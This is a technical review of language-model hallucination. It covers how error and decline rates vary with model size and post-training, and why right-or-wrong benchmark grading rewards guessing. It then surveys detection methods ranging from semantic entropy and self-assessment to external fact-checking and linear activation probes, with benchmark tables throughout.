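| Attempting something impossible in theory | Large fall, from 84% to 32% across size groups | Moderate: 17 models, but the larger ones are also newer, and the gpt-oss pair barely differs |
| Treating a plausible invented name as real | Smaller fall, from 88% to 61%, and from 100% to 85% for JavaScript and Rust packages | Moderate: the trend could be chance, and the gpt-oss pair shows no improvement |
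| Unsupported claims late in a long answer | Fall, although the larger model's lead can shrink as the answer goes on | Moderate: three families, but no model above 32 billion parameters and no human check of the labels |
| Contradicting a supplied source | Fall up to about 8 billion parameters, with no clear trend beyond | Weak: automatic scorers, and size mixed up with reasoning |
| Repeating a common misconception | Rise in 2021, reversed in later models | Good that the rise was not a general law, weak on the effect of size today |
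| Answering a known fact wrongly | Unknown for the rate; certainty about the same | Very weak: one pair of models |

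## Separating what a model knows from how readily it guesses

A commercial model's hallucination rate depends on how many questions it can answer and how often it guesses at the rest. Larger pretraining runs mainly increase the number of questions it can answer. How often it guesses depends heavily on post-training, in which developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" or accidentally teach it to guess. Published scores combine the two effects, so a small model that guesses less often can have a lower hallucination rate than a much larger one.

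The first AA-Omniscience results, published in November 2025, are a good example. The hallucination rate is again the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The table gives each model's answers as shares of all questions, calculated from the scores Jackson and colleagues published. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
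|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku, a small and cheap model, but its hallucination rate was three times as high. Size seems to matter more for accuracy than for hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 may rank first in accuracy because of its 3 trillion parameters, a figure Elon Musk had just disclosed. It attributed Anthropic's lead in the net score to low hallucination rates. General ability was also a poor guide to the net score. The older Llama 3.1 405B had one of the better net scores, while gpt-oss-120b, which beats it on most other tests, guessed too often to score well.

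### Later training changes how often a model declines

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and found that larger models avoid fewer questions. The early models often gave an evasive or irrelevant reply to a hard question, while larger models that had also gone through post-training more often gave a plausible wrong answer. Since size and post-training often changed together, the trend does not show that size itself makes a model guess.

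Newer models show that developers can reduce guessing. In the post that accompanied their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but the newer one gave roughly a third as many false ones.

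The post also argues that small models can avoid hallucinating. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must judge whether it knows enough to answer.

Post-training can also make a model more likely to guess. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by Song and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. It also cites Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models generally hallucinate less on tasks that call for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where they should refuse.

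### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how researchers grade them. *Nature* accepted a later version of the paper, whose title Georgia Tech gives as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

1. After pretraining, a model is unsure of the answers to some questions.
2. It can respond to such a question by guessing or by declining.
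3. Most influential tests give one point for a right answer, and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
4. On these tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.
5. Developers train and select models to do well on these tests.
6. Models therefore learn to guess when they are unsure.

The first premise rests on a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate. The bound is about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with errors, minus corrections for miscalibration and for questions with few plausible wrong answers. For facts that follow no pattern, it reduces to the earlier bound based on facts that appear exactly once in training.

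For the third premise, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The fourth premise is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing a date correctly. Without a penalty, its expected score is

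0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and declining scores 0. On 100 such questions, guessing earns about 30 points and produces about 70 false answers. If each wrong answer costs one point, the expected score becomes

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

so the model should decline. In general, if the chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

At 30% confidence, answering raises the expected score only if the penalty is below 3/7, or about 0.43 points. To set the threshold at a chosen confidence t, the tester solves t = k/(1 + k) for the penalty k. This gives t/(1 − t), the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%.

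OpenAI's results from April 2025 show that a model can improve on accuracy while hallucinating more. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the reasoning model o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. Its predecessor o1 had scored 47% and 16%, and the smaller o4-mini scored 36% and 48%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and attributed o4-mini's result to its smaller store of knowledge.

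If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% and o1 attempted 63%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. On a test that counts only right answers, o3 scores higher, 59 to 47. If the test also subtracts one point for each mistake, o1 scores higher, 31 to 26. The two models tie when the penalty for a mistake is 12/17, or about 0.7 points.

### Objections to the argument

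The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that none of this is new. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had already noticed the problem, and they list school and university entrance exams that deduct points for wrong answers. They add a call for the main benchmarks to use stated penalties for wrong answers, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the others still reward guessing.

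The fifth premise is the weakest. Developers do advertise their benchmark scores, but the 2025 paper reports no experiment in which the same model was trained with and without a penalty for mistakes. It shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure its effect. Some developers have resisted the incentive. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, declined to answer most SimpleQA questions when nearly all the leading benchmarks gave no credit for declining.

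Penalties also work only if a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. A stated threshold would prevent few of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on questions a model normally answers correctly.

A penalty can also favour a model that answers no questions, so a net score needs an accuracy figure beside it. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero on AA-Omniscience, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

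Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined is crude. A long biography counts as wrong whether it contains one falsehood or twenty, and a model can express doubt without declining, for example by leaving out a detail or asking a question. They also argue that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails to find the answer.

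### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced its test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, and uses 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives that rate for Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon in the update of 7 November. Artificial Analysis rounds the figure to 4% and lists it for the model's medium reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Argon also scored 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, came third at 8%. According to Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%.

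A year earlier, Google's best model was among the most likely to guess. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for the model and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 85%. Knowing more could not by itself explain a fall from 85% to 4%, because the rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Even allowing for the change in questions, the newer models must decline to answer far more often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination as one of the two main reasons for that model's higher overall score.

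At the other extreme, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a hallucination rate of about 94%, according to an unconfirmed figure from June 2026. If the figure is right, the model almost never declines to answer. It could still have extensive knowledge, since it did well on climate change in Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references.

The most accurate model on the current test also guesses often. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, the highest of any model. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it does not answer correctly.

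Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy must be between 45%, the cut-off Voss mentions, and about 66%, because a higher figure would have put its net score in the top three. It therefore answers about 2% of all questions falsely. Fable answers at least 13 more questions per 100 correctly, but also gets about 10 more wrong. On these figures, Carbon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does between 1.2 and 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

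Artificial Analysis also penalizes guessing in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, much as Kalai and colleagues had urged. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) ranked Carbon first on both the index and its AA-Omniscience component.

This formula can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly and makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%, and it earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for not hallucinating. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, and its total falls from 10.04 points to 10.00. The net score would instead rise from 67 to 68.

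### When a model has to write at length

AA-Omniscience calls for short answers and allows models to decline. HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, calls for long answers with citations. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

In the first three subjects, an automated judge samples up to five claims from each answer and looks up the source cited for each. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims counted this way. In programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, import or function call. On more than 120 claims about research papers, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators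 97% of the time on whether the source was correct and 88% on whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

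Web search helped most with research and medical questions, but it did not help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal questions or Opus with programming. It reduced invented sources more than misreported ones. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the share of claims that the source did not support fell only from 74% to 52%, partly because the models could not open PDFs they found.

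Larger models in a family do better here. Average hallucination rates fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, all without reasoning. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, did worst in its family, at 80% compared with 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. Haiku often declines to answer, which helps on a test of short answers but helps much less when the task is to write several paragraphs and the judge checks only the claims a model makes.

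Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions to see when they decline to answer. Some questions concerned real but obscure artworks and research papers, and others used the same wording to ask about invented ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains some trace of an obscure item, enough to encourage a guess but not enough for a correct answer. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often.

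### How to compare models fairly

A fair comparison reports the share of questions that each model answers correctly, answers partly correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. Readers can then calculate the hallucination rate with any denominator and the net score with any penalty for wrong answers. The models must receive the same questions and instruction about declining, and the report should state their reasoning settings and whether they could search the web.

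If one model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it is better whatever a mistake costs. If it gives more of both, the choice depends on the penalty at which the two models tie:

k = (difference in right answers)/(difference in wrong answers)

The model that answers more is better unless the penalty for a mistake exceeds k, in which case the more cautious model is better. For o3 and o1 on PersonQA, k is about 0.7. A person looking for leads to check might prefer o3, while someone who will publish the answers unchecked should prefer o1.

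A single run tests a model at only one level of caution, which the developer or the prompt may have set. Kalai and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a different stated confidence threshold each time. As the threshold rises, a model that can judge its own knowledge should decline more questions, and a larger share of its remaining answers should be right. If the model answers fewer questions but the share of right answers doesn't rise, it has become more cautious without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

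To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to compare models from one family with the same post-training. They should test each model twice, once allowing it to decline and once requiring an answer. The second test shows how much the model can recall. Comparing the two shows which of the declined questions it would have answered correctly and which it would have answered wrongly.

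## Detecting hallucinations from the model's answers

Even a cautious model gives some false answers, so its users need a way to find them. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an output is to be hallucinated. Some detectors need only the model's text, or the text and token probabilities, so they also work on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

Researchers usually report one of two measures. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged items that are hallucinated) against recall (the share of hallucinations that the detector flags). Guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the base rate, which is the share of hallucinated items in the test set, so an AUC-PR means little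 unless the base rate is also known.

### Token probabilities from a single answer

The detector that needs the least computation uses the probabilities of the tokens in one answer, if the provider reveals them, and requires no further calls to the model. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, and a low value is a sign of possible hallucination. Long answers have low products whatever their quality, so some versions average the logarithms of the probabilities or use only the lowest probability.

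This simple method is hard to improve on for short answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared it with semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers, on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family. Across five sets of questions with short answers, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 and scored higher on only one set. On programming problems, however, semantic entropy scored 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the probability of the whole answer.

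Token probabilities can understate a model's confidence in an answer, because the model may divide its probability among several wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. No single wording has a probability above 50%, although the model gives Paris 90% in total. Detection based on token probabilities also misses any false answer to which the model gives a high probability.

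### Comparing an answer with other samples

If a model has learned a fact, its answers should state that fact consistently, whereas its guesses should vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this idea to build a detector that needs only the model's text output. They had GPT-3 write a passage about a person at temperature 0, then 20 more at temperature 1. For each sentence in the first passage, they asked ChatGPT whether each of the 20 samples supported it. The sentence's score is the average of the answers, with "no" counted as 1 and "yes" as 0.

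The method was tested on 238 passages in which human annotators had found errors in 73% of the sentences. It had an AUC-PR of 0.93, compared with 0.73 for guessing and at most 0.88 for GPT-3's own token probabilities. In a harder test, which excluded passages that were entirely invented, the method had to find only the sentences that were entirely false. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.30 for guessing.

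Checking a passage meant generating 20 more and comparing each of its sentences with each of them, which took about 160 comparisons for an average passage of eight sentences. Two changes reduced this work with little loss of accuracy. Replacing ChatGPT with a small classifier trained to recognise contradictions gave an AUC-PR of 0.925. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Neither change helps detect a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample.

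### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Nature*. The later version has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A classifier or a language model judges entailment. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
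3. Add up the probability p of the answers in each group, scale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

If the provider hides token probabilities, p is the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Seven of the ten answers mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1930. The entropy is

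−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers give 0. If the bridge really opened in 1931, ten answers of 1932 still get the most reassuring score possible. Such unanimity doesn't require complete certainty. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all ten samples with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

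The score also applies to the question, not to any one answer, so a user who received "1930" would see the same 0.80 as one who received "1932". SelfCheckGPT would score the two answers differently, because it compares a particular answer with the samples.

Most of the computation goes into generating the ten answers. Grouping them takes at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because each new answer has to be compared with only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues made these comparisons with a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, whose judgements matched their own labels on 93% to 96% of pairs.

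In their experiments with OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions. The model's ten answers to a question had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when it got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. Farquhar and colleagues tested models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings.

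"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on longer text by splitting 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

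Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It isn't meant for errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats. Grouping can also cause false alarms. When a model said in some samples that a television service launched in 1998 and in others that it launched on 1 October 1998, the method put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

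Results on newer models are mixed. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 on seven benchmarks, with 30 to 200 questions in each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62. Across the study's four models, 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the benchmark, had zero entropy because all the samples fell into one group.

The way the team grouped answers may partly explain the poor results. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, rather than testing for entailment. Two answers that differ only in a year or a digit can look nearly identical by that test. A score computed from the same similarities, but without forming groups, raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques, so the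 sampled answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. On the other five benchmarks the ungrouped score reached only 0.54 to 0.67, so better grouping would probably not have made the method work well there.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, got better results with an entailment classifier and five samples. Semantic entropy averaged 0.76 across four recent models and three question sets, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.75 for GPT-5-mini.

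Sampling is less suited to long reasoning. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out that generating many solutions takes a lot of compute, and that correct solutions can take different routes, which makes them hard to compare. If a problem has a short final answer, one can compare just the final answers, but this does not show whether a step in the reasoning is false.

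### Asking the model whether its answer is true

A more direct approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its own estimate that the answer is true, called P(True). The method requires one short extra call to the model and access to token probabilities.

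"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. In almost all cases, larger models were better at judging their own answers. Showing a model five of its samples before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, was poorly calibrated and tended to stay close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

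Larger models were better judges, but their answers were also harder for models of every size to judge. These two effects work against each other when a model judges its own answers. In these experiments, the improvement in judgement was the stronger effect.

Later evidence supports the trend only weakly. In the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) seemed to improve with model size, but its average AUROC was only 0.70. More recent work has looked at stated confidence, a related measure that needs no token probabilities because the model writes a number such as "80%" beside its answer. Wang and Zhang compared stated confidence with sampling methods, and the table gives average AUROCs over the same models and questions.

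| Method | Answers generated per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence in several candidate answers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with an entailment classifier | 6 | 0.78 |
| Stated confidence in several candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 |

The second and last rows come from a prompt for the model to list possible answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to one. Using this prompt once did about as well as semantic entropy with a fraction of the compute. Comparing an answer with alternatives may make a model less overconfident.

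Wang and Zhang's data allow one comparison within a model family, and in it the larger model's stated confidence was no better at detecting wrong answers. They tried four ways of asking for confidence on three sets of questions. When they asked only once, Qwen3-30B had a lower AUROC than Qwen3-4B in 11 of the 12 cases. When they averaged over five samples, each model had the higher AUROC in six cases. This doesn't refute Kadavath and colleagues, because stated confidence isn't P(True), and Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. But it does mean that a larger model can't be assumed to assess itself better without testing.

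The confidence a model states can also be far too high. When Qwen3-4B reasoned through the HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, it answered 26% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 64 percentage points on average. Stated confidence can be used to rank answers from more to less trustworthy, but not as the probability that an answer is correct.

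### Questioning the model about each fact

Sampling whole passages wastes computation on parts that contain no facts. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker et al., 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that checks one fact at a time. Suppose a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Software picks out the names and dates, and a small model writes a question for each, such as "In which years did Argentina win the World Cup?" The original model answers at low temperature. If its answer is 1978, 1986 and 2022, another model detects the mismatch and marks the years as hallucinated.

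Facts that match go through a second check, a statistical test on the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the new answer. The test marks the fact as hallucinated if these probabilities are close to equal. This step requires token probabilities, but a user can run both checks on a different, open model.

ConFactCheck needed about 3.8 calls per answer, while SelfCheckGPT needed 20 samples. The reduction in time was smaller, from 13.4 to 9.5 seconds with Llama 3.1. Gupta and colleagues' accuracy results are mixed, although they report that ConFactCheck is more accurate than existing methods. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, it scored higher than the prompt-based version of SelfCheckGPT in three, tied in one and scored lower in four. On the GPT-3 biographies, it had an AUC-PR of about 0.86, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for SelfCheckGPT.

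Questions about random words from the answer did nearly as well as questions about names and dates, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model answer again rather than from choosing the facts carefully. Poor questions do cause errors. For example, "Who was the building named after?" is useless without context that identifies the building. If the model has learned a false date, it is likely to give the same date both times, so the check would miss the error.

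### Checking claims against outside evidence

All these methods test a model against itself or, at best, against another model. An outside source can reveal an error even when the model repeats it every time. In the bridge example, ten answers of 1932 have zero entropy, but a reliable page that gives 1931 shows that all ten are wrong.

The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into claims small enough to be either true or false, and to rewrite each so it makes sense alone ("it opened in 1932" becomes "the bridge opened in 1932"). A program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. FActScore, which Gupta and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their method, splits and verifies text in this way. This approach needs only the text of the answer from the model being checked, but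 an answer with 30 claims takes at least 30 searches and 30 judgements.

Manakul and colleagues measured the benefit of outside evidence by replacing SelfCheckGPT's samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. AUC-PR rose from 0.53 to 0.65 on the harder task of finding entirely false sentences in partly accurate passages, but barely changed for errors of all kinds. The conditions were favourable because the team already had the right article for every passage.

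The comparison method also matters. When the team compared individual words instead of asking ChatGPT, the Wikipedia paragraph gave much worse results than the samples, because one paragraph contains too few words to judge a whole passage.

A knowledge graph makes the lookup more exact. A program turns the claim into a triple, such as (bridge, opening year, 1932), matches the bridge to its entry in the graph and compares the stored year with the claimed one. Hron and colleagues used this kind of lookup to grade their models' answers. When the claim is written in ordinary prose, the program may also extract the wrong triple or match it to another bridge of the same name.

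Failing to find a claim in a knowledge graph is much weaker evidence of an error than finding a contradiction. A bridge has one opening year, so a different year in the graph shows that either the claim or the graph is wrong. An album has many tracks, so a missing title proves an error only if the graph's list is complete. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true and the graph covers 70% of the true ones. A detector that flags everything it can't confirm will flag 24 true claims along with the 20 false ones, so more than half of its warnings will be false alarms. A detector is more useful if it reports "contradicted" and "not found" separately.

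Gaps like these occur in practice. For example, the automated checker used by Smith and colleagues failed to confirm some real papers. Manakul and colleagues consider it infeasible to have a database for every use of a language model. The source can also be wrong. For instance, the two websites that disagree about Nixon's retirement date cannot both be right.

### Choosing a detector

Whether to check an answer using the model itself or an outside source should depend first on the kind of error expected. Sampling and self-assessment suit questions on which the model is likely to guess, such as obscure dates. Only outside evidence is dependable for errors the model may have learned, such as common misconceptions and outdated facts. Checking a summary requires no search, because the user has already supplied the source document. Invented software packages are even easier to detect, because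 a registry lookup shows whether a package exists.

Budget and access then narrow the choice:

- With one answer and its token probabilities, use the probability of the answer.
- With text only and a single call, ask for several candidate answers with probabilities.
- With about five calls, sample that same prompt and average the stated confidence. For long passages, use SelfCheckGPT with four samples.
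- With labelled examples from the intended task, train a small classifier on several signals together. One that Pawar and colleagues trained on token probabilities and differences in meaning came within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20 of 26 tests.
- With access to the model's internal activations, a probe is another option.

Each of these methods needs a threshold for raising a warning. The threshold should be set using labelled examples of the task, because the best method and the meaning of its scores vary between models and datasets. A common way to save compute is to run a lightweight detector on every answer and search for evidence only on the answers it flags. This misses confident errors that the search could have caught. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, it is safer to search for evidence on every important claim. Elsewhere, it is safer to check a random sample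 of the unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the detector misses.

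## Detecting hallucinations from the model's internal activations

Sampling more answers or searching for evidence adds calls to every check. A probe avoids these calls by using the activations the model already computes as it generates an answer. But the probe requires access to those activations, which providers of closed commercial models don't reveal.

### Building a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, the activation vector, from which the next layer computes a new one. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes one of these vectors, h, and estimates the probability p that the answer is wrong:

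p = σ(w·h + b)

The list w holds one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to turn the total into a probability p. Suppose a vector had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and training had produced w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = 0.1. The total would be 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, and p would be 0.77.

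Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Ask the model a large number of questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. Save h for each answer, at one chosen layer and token.
3. Adjust w and b so that p is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
4. Calculate the AUROC on questions that played no part in the training or in the choice of layer and token.

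A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples instead of finding a general pattern. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), one probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the 15,090 answers it was trained on but only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each vector from 5,120 numbers to 512 before fitting the probe raised the score on new answers to 0.89. A stronger penalty on large weights, without compression, worked slightly better.

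### Which layer and which token to read

The best layer to probe is often near the middle of the model, but it varies by model and task. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On questions from TruthfulQA, the best layer was the 14th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and the 18th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the AUROC was 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. A developer who uses the middle layer without searching for the best one therefore loses little detection performance.

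The choice of token can matter more. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes at several token positions. The table gives the AUROC on trivia questions for these probes and for a simpler detector that uses only the model's output scores.

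| What the detector reads | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Activations at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Activations at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Lowest output score in the exact answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Reading the activations at the tokens of the exact answer gave the best results, but this requires locating the answer in the output first. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to do this, which adds a model call.

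A probe on the activations at the end of the question can predict whether the model is likely to answer correctly, before it writes anything. The probe can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because these activations are the same whichever answer follows. In Rathmayr and colleagues' study, where the probed model read answers written by other models, a probe at this position had an AUROC of only 0.52. They instead averaged the activations over all the tokens of the response, which also meant they didn't have to locate the exact answer within it.

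### How simple the signal is

Lee and colleagues argue that a linear probe is enough, though researchers have proposed many more elaborate ones. They had each model read ready-made true and false answers and averaged the activation vectors of each group. They call the difference between the two averages the mean shift, δ. Scoring answers only by how far their activations lie along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. A linear probe using the full activation vectors reached 0.952, so the mean shift captures most, but not all, of the signal.

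When they removed δ from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. The same would happen with any signal that a linear probe can use, because without δ, true and false answers have the same average in every direction and a linear probe has nothing to fit. There is better evidence that the signal is simple: replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise found differences of at most 0.01 in twelve comparisons.

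This may not hold for every task. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neural networks do significantly better than linear probes at scoring individual tokens in free text. It still makes sense to try a linear probe first, because it takes little compute to train and a more complex probe is only worth using if it performs better.

Lee and colleagues then tested 25 models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROC within each model size group, using each model's best layer.

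| Parameters | Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval (dialogue) | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.7 billion | 6 | 0.865–0.912 | 0.921–0.948 | 0.910–0.942 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 3 | 0.922–0.940 | 0.952–0.960 | 0.940–0.947 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 10 | 0.936–0.953 | 0.961–0.970 | 0.951–0.958 |
| 13 to 14 billion | 3 | 0.941–0.967 | 0.964–0.972 | 0.957–0.960 |
| 32 billion | 1 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
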